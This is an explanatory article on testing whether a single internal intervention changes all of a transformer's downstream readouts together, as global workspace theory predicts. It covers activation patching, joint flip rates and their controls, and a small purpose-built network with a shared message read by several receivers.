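# Testing whether one internal intervention changes all of a transformer's downstream readouts together

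## Global broadcast, transformer readouts and internal interventions

Global workspace theory is an account of how a brain with many specialised parts comes to act as a whole on one piece of information. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in the 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. In Baars and Franklin's (2003) summary, the brain is a collection of specialised networks, and a "global workspace" holds a small, fleeting content and broadcasts it to many of them. The workspace also lets competing and cooperating inputs come together. Baars meant the theory to explain conscious experience, but its core claim is about the flow of information, which can also be studied in a machine.

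Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models contain something like a workspace. If so, one content inside the network feeds many later computations, and replacing it should change every result that depends on it to the answer that fits the new content, an outcome called a coordinated flip here. If the content feeds a single circuit, replacing it should have a local effect, changing some of those results and leaving the rest the same. Nobody can run this experiment cleanly on a brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that it "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The experiment is feasible in a transformer because researchers can read and overwrite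 every internal number.

### The broadcast claim

Different processors in the brain recognise faces, handle spatial orientation, parse sentences and keep the body upright. They all run in parallel, mostly without awareness. In Baars's model, as Dehaene (2026) summarises it in a lecture, only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output to a limited-capacity workspace, which passes that output to all the other processors.

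Dehaene and Naccache (2001) turned this into a hypothesis about neurons. Long-distance connections link specialised areas, so modules that aren't directly connected can still access each other's contents through a common "communication protocol". Five kinds of system have to be on the network: perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. The motor and language connections explain why people can report a content once it enters the workspace. States compete for the workspace, with one subset of workspace neurons amplifying its own activity and inhibiting the rest, so that one state holds the workspace for a while before another replaces it. A content enters only if its activity grows and lasts long enough for other processes to reach it. Whether entry is all-or-none is a further claim, with its own tests.

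On this account, the winning content stays where it was in the brain, in its original format, and becomes accessible from elsewhere without being copied to a central location. Anyone looking for a workspace in a transformer should therefore not expect to find a separate component.

Broadcast is also only one part of the theory. Butlin and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, list four conditions: specialised modules working in parallel, a bottleneck, broadcast to all modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already holds. Swapping a content and observing the results mainly tests broadcast, so a network could pass that test without having specialised modules.

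### Availability, use and local competition

In the theory, broadcast makes a content available without requiring every process to act on it. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, compare it to a fire alarm, which goes out widely because nobody can know in advance who will have to respond. Each listener interprets the alarm according to local conditions. Dehaene and Naccache also predict that automated chains from stimulus to response can finish while the workspace is busy with something else.

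Suppose an experimenter replaces the content "soccer" with "rugby" inside a language model. The model's answer to a question about the number of players on a side should change from 11 to 15. Its answer to a question about the capital of Peru should stay the same, which is not evidence against broadcast. But a computation that needs the sport and still uses soccer also shows no change. Unless the experimenter decides beforehand which results depend on the content, every failure can be explained as "available but unused", and the broadcast claim becomes impossible to refute.

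A candidate can also win a competition without being broadcast. Two candidates can suppress each other inside a single circuit, with the winner setting only that circuit's output. For example, "rugby" might beat "soccer" in the last few layers of a network, where it chooses the word to print, while all the earlier computation still uses "soccer". Intervening in those last layers would then change the printed sport but not the number of players.

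In human vision, judgement and action can follow different estimates of an object's size. In the size illusions that Dehaene and Naccache describe, two objects have the same length, but one looks shorter because of its surroundings. People who reach for the objects immediately still shape their grip to something close to the true size. If there is a short delay between the object's disappearance and the reach, the grip starts to follow the illusion. The accurate size information therefore guides only the grip, and is lost soon after the object disappears.

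A long chain of effects also does not establish global broadcast. A word flashed too briefly for awareness can trigger visual, semantic and motor processing in sequence without entering the global workspace. To address this, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) requires that a candidate workspace support at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting, and that disrupting it disrupt several functions. These criteria exclude a variable that feeds only one function in a pipeline, as well as a single output that reappears later in the pipeline under another name.

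A content may meet this standard, with all its readouts flipping together, without being part of a unified stream. Butlin and colleagues distinguish a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms govern what gets in and what it then affects, from a mere set of widely accessible representations. In a mere set, some contents might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, each by its own route.

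### What happens in a forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position the network keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. At the first layer this vector encodes little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then reads it, computes something and adds the result:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l, aₗ is what attention brings in from this and earlier positions, and mₗ is the output of a small network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and continues the computation with one more position. Each pass through the layers is called a forward pass.

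Information thus travels up through the layers and, via attention, from earlier positions to later ones. Layer 60 cannot correct layer 20 at the same position, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops that constantly make such corrections. Information can return to the lower layers only through the output, when a generated token re-enters at the first layer and becomes available to every layer.

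Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example of how much information the residual stream holds. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early layers combine the two names at the token "Jordan", and the MLPs then work like a database lookup. According to Nanda, they retrieve basketball, Chicago and other facts before the word "sport" appears. Attention later moves basketball to the end of the sentence. Chicago was equally available but contributes nothing to the answer.

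Availability alone is weak evidence for a workspace, because nearly everything in a transformer is available to later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and all later layers take that sum as input. This applies to the name of a sport as much as to routine details such as the current word's part of speech. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* accordingly credits the bare transformer with only minimal global availability and rates its evidence for a capacity limit as weak. To be worth testing, a workspace claim has to distinguish contents that many downstream processes use from the many others that are available but not used this way.

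Gurnee and colleagues do pick some out, with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer they measure how a tiny change in the residual stream shifts the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

Combining Jₗ with the unembedding matrix gives each vocabulary token a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The J-space is the set of sparse combinations of these directions. In the middle layers, about 25 of them are typically active at a position, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The J-space is therefore small enough to be an interesting candidate, but it is a rough one because the basic method only covers concepts that have a single-token name.

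### Patching, ablation and probes

Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer" strongly, and the model then output "Soccer".

**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation, or part of one, with a value from another run or concept and lets the computation continue. In the simplest version, a researcher records the residual stream in a run about rugby and pastes it into the run about soccer. This carries over everything else that differs between the runs as well. The coordinate swap that Gurnee and colleagues use is more sparing:

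h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two J-lens directions (Soccer and Rugby), c gives their strengths in the activation h, and σ exchanges those strengths. The swap leaves the component of h outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. After the swap, the model named rugby. Across fourteen such categories, swaps along J-lens directions put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs on 88% of trials.

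**Ablation** removes something instead of replacing it. For a direction v, one subtracts the activation's component along it, h − (h·v / |v|²)v, and for a whole component one can set the output to zero. Removing the Soccer direction would show whether the answer needs it. But ablation doesn't give a prediction of which answer should come instead, and a wrong answer can result from general damage as well as from the loss of one content. Patching gives a specific prediction, "Rugby", so it is better for distinguishing a coordinated flip from a malfunctioning network. Both methods depend on how accurate the direction is. Nanda expects ablation along J-lens directions to remove only a fraction of a concept, and expects such errors to hurt interventions more than observation.

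A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from internal activations, for example to tell soccer runs from rugby runs. It can decode information that the network itself may not use. Another test by Gurnee and colleagues shows how large this difference can be. They split the typical activation pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The remainder carried about 93% of the pattern's variance, so a probe would have had plenty of signal to read. Swapping along the remainder brought the new item into the top five on only 5% of trials, while swapping along the small J-space part, at equal magnitude, did so on 59%.

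### Four readouts

A readout is a measurement taken after an intervention, and four kinds matter most. The most direct is the next token, because the network scores every candidate. The second is later reasoning, in which the model uses the content to reach another answer, such as the number of players on a side when the content is a sport. The third is a probe reading, which shows whether a later layer now encodes the new content, regardless of the model's output. A probe at the edited layer would only detect the edit. The fourth is a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request, and software executes it and adds the result to the text for the next step.

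The values below illustrate how the two hypotheses might look for the swap from soccer to rugby. The last column shows one of several local patterns.

| Readout | Before the swap | Coordinated flip | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token: name the sport | Soccer | Rugby | Rugby |
| Later reasoning: players on a side | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Probe in a later layer | soccer | rugby | soccer |
| Tool call: look up fixtures | soccer fixtures | rugby fixtures | soccer fixtures |

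Three of these four readouts consist of tokens. Once the model has printed "Rugby", the word is part of its input, and the number of players and the fixture search can follow from it even if the edit changed only the choice of that word. Four matching changes in a single transcript may therefore be one change made by the edit and three that followed from it. To avoid this, the readouts have to come from separate continuations of the same edited run.

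## How to test whether readouts change together

The usual activation patching experiment gives one readout from three forward passes: one on a donor text, one on a recipient text, and one on the recipient text with a donor activation pasted in. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, notes that researchers normally repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

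A coordinated flip involves several readouts, so the experimenter has to settle more in advance. For a swap from soccer to rugby, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the two contents, and write a passage that implies soccer without naming it, for example by mentioning Lionel Messi's sport. The model then cannot copy the word from the text.
2. List the readouts that need the sport, each with the answer that rugby implies. Only questions with different answers for the two sports are useful. "Is it a team sport?" gets a yes either way.
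3. List some readouts that do not need the sport, such as the capital of Peru. These should stay the same.
4. Ask every question about unpatched soccer and rugby passages, and drop the items that the model gets wrong. A model that doesn't know the size of a rugby team cannot flip to it.
5. Fix the layers, token positions and strength of the patch, using items that will not count towards the score.
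6. Apply this patch unchanged for every readout, and compare each answer with the list. If the number of players goes from 11 to 9, it has changed but it has not flipped.

Step 5 matters because an experimenter who picks the best layer for each question can get four flips from four different patches, which would not be evidence of shared content.

### Separate prompts or one shared state

Gurnee and colleagues come close to this procedure in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wrote separate prompts about different properties of one country, such as its capital and its main language. They made the same J-lens swap in each prompt, at every token position across a band of middle layers. They reported how often the swap worked for each kind of question, but not how often it worked for all the questions about the same pair of countries.

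The swap is the same in every prompt, but it acts on different activations, including those at the question's tokens. In the prompt about the capital, it writes the new country at the positions where the network looks up capitals, and in the prompt about the language, at the positions where the network looks up languages. A network that kept a separate copy of the country for each lookup could therefore pass the test.

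A stricter design patches a passage once and then tests several questions on the same patched state. As a transformer processes a text, the software saves vectors called keys and values for every layer and position. Later tokens get information about earlier ones only through this cache, and they cannot alter it because attention only carries information forward through the text. The experimenter runs the passage with the patch in place, saves the cache, and appends a different question to each copy, with no further editing. Every question therefore starts from the same cached values. If the model's answer changes for the name of the sport but not for the number of players, the difference must come from how the model uses that state for each question.

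The passage has to come before the question, because a question changes how the network processes the text that follows it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by putting different questions in front of the same passage. When the question was about when the events took place, the token "past" appeared in the J-lens at positions inside the passage. When the model only had to continue the passage, "past" never appeared, although the model still chose the right tense. Putting the passage first avoids this difference between branches. But the model may then reach the end of the passage without having worked out the sport, so it helps to check with the J-lens or a probe before patching.

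Branching also lets the old content return. A patch at layer 40 leaves the clues about soccer in the passage's cache for the layers below. When the model processes the question, its lower layers can attend to these clues and infer soccer again. A swap that also covers the question would change this back to rugby. A flip is therefore stronger evidence for a shared content in a branched run than in a run where the swap covers the question, but a failure to flip is weaker evidence against one. Ideally, researchers would run both designs on the same items.

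### Counting joint flips

The joint flip rate is the share of test items on which all the chosen readouts flip. The separate flip rates p₁ to pₙ only set limits for it:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint flip rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because the readout with the lowest rate flips on every item where all the readouts flip. For the lower limit, readout i fails to flip on a share 1 − pᵢ of the items. The joint rate is lowest when no two readouts fail on the same item. The failures then cover a share n − (p₁ + … + pₙ) of the items, and the joint flips are the remainder. If the readouts flip independently, the expected joint rate is the product of the separate rates.

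Suppose the name of the sport flips on 80% of items, the shape of the ball on 70%, the number of players on 60% and the fixture search on 50%. The share of items on which all four flip could be as low as 0, because the rates add up to 2.6, which is less than 3. It could be as high as 0.5, the lowest of the four rates. If the readouts flipped independently, it would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. The same rates therefore fit both a network in which all four readouts never flip on the same item and one in which the other three flip whenever the fixture search does. With middling rates like these, the joint rate has to be counted directly. If all four rates were 0.95, counting would add little, because the joint rate would have to lie between 0.80 and 0.95.

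A joint rate above the product is not yet evidence for a shared content. Patches work better on some items than on others, for instance because the direction for "soccer" fits the activations well in one passage and badly in another. Gurnee and colleagues found that their swaps failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patch lands on half of the items and that four readouts flip independently within each half:

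| Items | Share of items | Flip rate of each readout | Joint flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch lands | 50% | 90% | 65.6% |
| Patch misses | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| All items | 100% | 50% | 32.8% |

Each readout flips on half of all items, so if the readouts were independent, they would all flip together on 6.25% of items. The actual rate is five times as high, even though the readouts are independent within each half of the items.

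The experimenter can deal with this by sorting the items into groups before looking at any readout, for example by how strongly the original concept appears in the unpatched run, and then computing the joint rate within each group. Among the items that the patch fits best, the joint rate itself matters more than how far it exceeds the product, because global broadcast predicts that nearly all of these items flip completely. In the table, about a third of the well-patched items still have at least one readout that does not follow the new content.

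The score should also include the readouts that do not depend on the sport, and an item should count as a coordinated flip only if these stay the same. A patch that changes the model's answer for the number of players to 15 and also changes its answer for the capital of Peru has probably damaged the computation.

### What each readout can prove

The name of the sport is the least informative readout. J-lens directions are constructed to make a token more likely, so a change in the name mostly confirms that the method works.

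The number of players is a better test, provided that the patch does not already contain the answer. The direction for "rugby" might overlap with the one for "15", in which case swapping in the sport would also swap in the number. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this problem using prompts such as one about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, where swapping spider for ant changes the answer from 8 to 6. They compared swapping the unspoken intermediate concept, here the animal, with swapping the answer directly, over different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only through a hidden "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Across their prompts, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

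A tool call can be weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may only have to name the sport again in a different format, as when it searches for "rugby fixtures". Asking it to book a pitch for two full teams would be a stronger test, because it would have to work out from the sport that 30 people will play. Readouts that depend on the same lookup, such as the number of players on one team and the total on the pitch, should not count as separate evidence, because they will nearly always change together.

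A consumer is a later part of the computation that reads a content and does something with it, so a probe does not count as one. At the patched site, the coordinate swap shifts the reading of a linear probe with weights w by w·V(σ(c) − c), whatever the network does next. The reading of a probe a few layers further up may also shift even if no layer has used the edit, because the edit is usually still in the residual stream.

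A better place to read the probe is at a token of the question, in a branched run where the patch covered only the passage, because the new content can reach that token only through attention. Even this reading shows only that the content arrived, not that anything used it. In an experiment with passages in different languages, Gurnee and colleagues found the language's name in the J-lens about equally often whether or not the task's answers followed a swap.

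Probe readings should therefore not count towards the joint flip rate. They are more useful as a separate record of how far the content has spread.

Readouts can also agree because every consumer passes on the same finished answer. He and Wu (2026) rule this out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* by using donors for which a consumer gives a different answer depending on whether it ignores, relays or recombines a message.

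### Patches that replace the cause of everything

If someone changes "soccer" to "rugby" in the prompt, every readout changes because the word is upstream of them all. This does not make the prompt a global workspace. A patch inside the network can change every readout for the same reason, and this may not be obvious.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for the extreme case. Suppose the donor and recipient texts have the same length, and the experimenter replaces the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at every position of one layer. Everything above that layer depends on the text only through these vectors, so the output is exactly what the donor text would have produced. This is true at any layer, however the network organises its computation. Every readout would flip whether the network had one shared copy of the sport or a separate copy for each task.

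Patching fewer positions gives a more informative result. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, processes a donor and a recipient movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the output still depended on the other word. But a patch at a single position can also be too early in the model. In the lowest layers, replacing the vector at the word "soccer" is almost the same as changing that word in the prompt.

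The control is to patch one layer at a time, at as few positions and along as few directions as possible, and to plot each readout's flip rate against depth. If the tasks use separate copies, a patch in an early layer may flip every readout, but a narrow patch in a later layer should reach only one copy at a time. If the tasks share one copy, a single narrow patch should still flip every readout across a range of middle layers.

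Another useful test is to hold the candidate content fixed while changing the rest of the activation. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on naming an item from a category, swaps outside the J-space had a small effect. This effect fell to zero when they kept the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, so it had also passed through the J-space. A patch that only replaced an upstream cause would not give this result, because the rest of the activation would still carry the change.

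### Patches that depend on the rest of the network

A readout may also fail to flip because the activations around the patch still fit the old content. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues study this with a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt a′. An experimenter can put a component's clean value into the corrupted run, or its corrupted value into the clean run. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

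INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Y is the output score and M is the component's value. For example, Y(a′, M(a)) is the score on the corrupted prompt with the clean value patched in. The term is zero if the component's effect doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the network.

Patching in one direction can give a very different estimate of a component's importance than patching in the other. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small helps to complete sentences with the right name. Putting its clean value into the corrupted run raised the score by 2.575, but putting its corrupted value into the clean run lowered the score by only 0.294.

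The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two methods' rankings of attention heads for prompts that differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the name task with less similar prompts, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A test of joint flips should therefore use passages that differ as little as possible and should swap in both directions, from soccer to rugby and from rugby to soccer.

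Even with these precautions, a failed patch does not prove that the content is irrelevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general work on the theory of deep learning, points out that several redundant circuits may support a behaviour, or that the behaviour may depend on a subspace rather than a single vector. In the soccer example, a second copy of the sport could keep the number of players at 11. This would count against a single shared content only if the experimenter had shown that the patch properly replaced the first copy.

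### Patches that open a new route

Some patches produce the right answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this can happen when an experimenter patches along a single direction. Let the direction be the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, rescaled to length 1:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

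The donor and recipient activations differ along v_disconnected, which nothing later in the network reads. They do not differ along v_dormant, although a change in that direction would affect the output. So neither direction contributes to the difference between the answers in a normal run. A patch along v adds half of the difference along v_disconnected to the v_dormant direction, which changes the output.

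Their toy network has three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, so the network copies its input, and normally only the third unit contributes to the output. With a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output even though the third unit still has the value 1.

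In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such cases illusions. Makelov and colleagues' criterion would also reject the direction of the third unit, which does carry the signal. Wu and colleagues add that the suspect directions in GPT-2's MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of the answers, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time. These are good objections to the criterion and to the evidence from GPT-2, but the toy network can still reach 5 through a unit that is otherwise always zero.

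A dormant direction could imitate a coordinated flip only if it affected every readout in the right way, which is harder than changing one answer. But an experimenter who trains a direction to flip all the readouts at once is searching for one that does this. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem than the MLP layers. That is somewhat reassuring for J-lens swaps, which act on the residual stream and do not train a direction on the answers.

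A whole donor vector is a useful comparison because it needs no training and transfers what the network computed at a site. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions often change the output more than the whole vector does. In the movie review task, a direction trained to produce the donor's answer moved the output three times as far as the whole vector did. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others push the output back. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of rewarding a larger one. If a trained direction flips more readouts than the whole donor vector at the same site, the extra flips are not evidence of how the network normally works.

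### Unnatural activations

Patched activations are often unlike anything the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining one point's first coordinate with another's second can give a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. They also found that three common methods, including patching along the average difference between two classes, shift activations away from the natural ones.

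Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate units that are inactive on every natural input. The result may then depend on the context. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, the same patch produces class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, the context value would have to reach 1 to produce class C. This is a particular problem for a test with several readouts, because each question provides a different context. An unnatural patch could flip the answer cleanly under one question and produce a strange answer under the next, and the experimenter might mistake this for a local effect.

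A patch's distance from natural activations does not always identify bad patches. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, then switched them off to see which successful patches depended on them. In a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at finding these patches, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the patches that worked properly.

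Liu and Chen had more success with a check further along in the network. They limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the unmodified models, no successful patch with a full donor vector relied on out-of-range activity by this measure. This result is the main reason to include real donor activations in a joint test, alongside any swap along chosen directions. However, in models with planted pathways, the check caught at most 2.6% of the bad successes when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when individual neurons left their normal range.

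The strength of a patch also affects the results. Liu and Chen trained directions on the unmodified models, then applied them at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength in models with planted pathways. In the two Pythia models, the more easily detected kinds of pathway dominated 39% to 63% of the successes on the pronoun task. Gurnee and colleagues' country swap succeeded more often at double strength. Flips that appear only at double strength deserve less weight than those that appear at normal strength.

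Intervening with a random direction of the same size, at the same layers and positions, shows how much any disturbance of this kind changes the readouts. This control is easy to pass, since a random direction will rarely change 11 players to 15. Swapping in a third sport is a stricter test. With basketball, the number of players should change to 5, and the name and the fixture search should change to match.

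## One message read by three receivers in a purpose-built network

Most of these controls are necessary because nobody can list all the routes by which a content travels through a transformer. He and Wu avoided this problem by building a network in which they knew every route between the modules. In one version, three modules read the same internal message, and replacing that message usually changed all three answers to match the new content. This is a clear case of a coordinated flip, but in a small network designed to have a workspace.

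### A language model with a built-in workspace

The network, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), has 6.9 million parameters and generates text one token at a time. It is not a transformer, because although two attention layers encode each input sentence separately, four recurrent modules do the rest of the computation. Each module updates a private state over several rounds.

Each input describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. Some sentences give the holder of an object ("The holder of football is Jeff."), and others give a person's location ("Jeff is in the room."). One module has a memory containing only the sentences about holders, another has a memory containing only the sentences about locations, and the remaining two have no memory to read. To answer "Where is the football?", the network has to find the holder in one memory and that person's location in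 the other, so information has to pass between modules. He and Wu call the module that produces the answer the receiver, and the module that holds the missing fact the source.

The network runs four rounds for each token. In every round, the two reading modules search their memories, and all four modules update their states and write a vector called a packet. The workspace then mixes the packets into one message:

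bʳ⁺¹ = Σₑ πₑʳ pₑʳ

Here pₑʳ is the packet from module e in round r, and πₑʳ is its share of the message, which is set by a learned competition between the modules and an empty option. All the modules receive the same message in the next round, and it influences what they look up. The output layer has no direct access to the message, so the message can affect the answer only through a receiver. No module reads the packets from the last round, so they serve as a control, and swapping one of them changed nothing.

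He and Wu chose which sentences each module could read, but trained the network only on final answers, so it had to learn what the modules should send each other. Four trained models answered 98% of 2,048 new two-step questions correctly. Setting every message to zero lowered each model's accuracy on these questions to between 21% and 27%, but lowered accuracy on questions that need only one memory by at most 2.3 percentage points.

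### Ignoring, relaying or recombining the message

The drop in accuracy shows that the models depend on the messages, but it doesn't show what the messages contain. The source might send the holder's name, which the receiver then looks up, or it might send the final answer, which the receiver only passes on.

He and Wu distinguished these cases by transplanting a packet from a donor input. In one example, the original input has Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor input has Bill in the kitchen, and the football is now with him. If the receiver ignores the transplanted packet, the answer stays "room". If it relays the donor's answer, the answer becomes "kitchen". If it combines the new holder, Bill, with the location it has stored for him, the answer becomes "hospital", which He and Wu call the hybrid answer. The hybrid answer is wrong for both inputs, so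 the network cannot get it by copying either one's answer.

A single transplanted packet produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%.

An ordinary patching experiment would not have distinguished relaying from recombining. Its donor would typically differ only in who holds the football, so Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, and both mechanisms would produce "hospital". He and Wu demonstrated this with two more models, which they trained with a source that could read both memories. For one of them, they randomised the receiver's facts during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch changed both models' answers to the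 donor's every time. With donors that gave the three possibilities different answers, the model with randomised facts relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

Relaying emerged even when He and Wu randomised the receiver's facts in only a quarter of the two-step training examples. Four more models trained this way gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Without any randomisation, models in which one module could read both memories still gave the hybrid answer about 97% of the time.

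A trained network can also leave its workspace almost unused, even when its architecture suggests global broadcast. He and Wu built two models with similar modules, a competition and a broadcast, but let one module read every sentence and connected the workspace directly to the output. These models answered every test question. Replacing the broadcast that the modules received with a donor's in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 answers, because the module that read every sentence carried out both steps by itself.

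### How the message changes the answer

In AFGW, a message can influence the receiver by changing its queries, the vectors the receiver uses to search its memory, or by entering its private state directly. He and Wu separated these two routes by intervening on the queries in the last round.

They first kept the transplanted message but restored the queries from the original run. The answer returned to the original in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, even though the message could still reach the receiver's state directly. They then kept the original message but installed the queries that the transplant had caused. This gave the same answer as the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore works by redirecting the search from Jeff's sentence to Bill's.

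Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration preserved 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect. He and Wu also used donors in which a third person held the object. Installing only the resulting queries gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, so the queries specify a particular person.

### One packet, three answers

He and Wu then trained a version with one source and three receivers. The source has information on who holds each object. One receiver has people's locations, another their colours and the third their access rights. The network runs its four rounds once per input, and each receiver then generates its answer from a private cache. No answer token goes back into the workspace or reaches another receiver. This builds the branched design described earlier into the network, so one printed answer cannot cause the other two.

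The table shows what should happen when a packet naming Bill replaces one naming Jeff. The colours and access rights are invented.

| Receiver | No intervention | New packet | New packet, location queries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | room | hospital | room |
| Colour | red | blue | blue |
| Access | office | laboratory | laboratory |

The third column is a coordinated flip, and the last is a local effect, in which one answer has separated from the others.

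He and Wu tested two trained models on 512 episodes each, using donors in which people's locations, colours and access rights also differed from the original. Transplanting one packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 860 of the 1,024 episodes, or 84% (448 for one model and 412 for the other). Without the transplant, they did so in 32 episodes, or 3%. The three receivers never all copied the donor's answers in the same episode.

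Most of the failures seem to be ordinary mistakes. Even without an intervention, the models answered all three questions correctly in only 458 and 416 episodes. He and Wu also replaced the whole message history by transplanting the source's packets from the first three rounds instead of one. All 1,024 sets of answers then matched the answers the same model gave when it read the hybrid facts as normal input, including its errors.

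The joint flip rate can also be compared with the rate independent receivers would produce. He and Wu report each receiver's hybrid answers for cases where ignoring, relaying and recombining predict three different answers. The failures in those cases set a minimum for each receiver's failures over all 512 episodes. The first model's receivers failed at least 28, 36 and 28 times, so their success rates are at most 94.5%, 93.0% and 94.5%. If the receivers were independent, the joint flip rate could not exceed the product of these limits.

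| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Location, hybrid answers in distinct cases | 132 of 160 | 132 of 160 |
| Colour, hybrid answers in distinct cases | 348 of 384 | 316 of 384 |
| Access, hybrid answers in distinct cases | 260 of 288 | 256 of 288 |
| Highest joint rate under independence | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| Observed joint rate | 87.5% | 80.5% |

The rates in the first three rows cover different subsets of the episodes, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Both observed rates are about four percentage points higher than they would be if the receivers were independent. Differences in difficulty between episodes can produce an excess this small, as in the earlier example of patches that succeed or fail, and a source with the wrong holder would cause errors in all three receivers at once. Better evidence that the receivers read the same content is that one packet, with only one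 route to them, produced three different answers that each fitted the new holder.

He and Wu produced the local effect by intervening on one receiver's queries. With the new packet in place, restoring the original queries returned that receiver to its original answer in all 2,926 cases where the packet had changed it. Installing only the new queries reproduced the full transplant's answer in 2,894 of those cases. The other two receivers' token scores stayed exactly the same.

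This locality follows from the wiring, because nothing a receiver does after its last read can reach the others. It still shows why a local effect at one site doesn't rule out shared content further upstream. If He and Wu had edited only the location queries, they would have seen one answer change and two stay the same, even though the network does broadcast the holder.

The broadcast was also built into the architecture. The models learned to use one packet together with three different memories. The result does not depend on competition for the workspace. In the single-receiver version, He and Wu trained models in which every module had a fixed, equal share of the message. Transplanting the source's first three packets gave 2,001 hybrid answers out of 2,048, the same number as in the models with learned competition. A coordinated flip is therefore evidence about how a network uses a content,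 but it does not show how that content was selected.

### A second route can hide the first

Real networks often have more than one route for the same information. He and Wu imitated this by adding a second connection between the two memory readers. They also switched off the workspace on half of the training examples, so that two models learned to work without it.

Setting the workspace to zero then made these models lose only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. Transplanting a packet, however, moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models were therefore using the workspace even though they could do without it, and the ablation alone would not have revealed that use.

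Part of the problem was that the ablation set the workspace to zero, a condition the models had encountered in training. Replacing the workspace's message with one from an unrelated input made 96 and 84 correct answers wrong. The transplant also had a smaller effect than in the main models, since the second route still carried the old holder. Transplanting the content of that route alone changed 171 and 123 answers. When a second route is available, an ablation that does no harm is therefore as inconclusive as a patch that fails.

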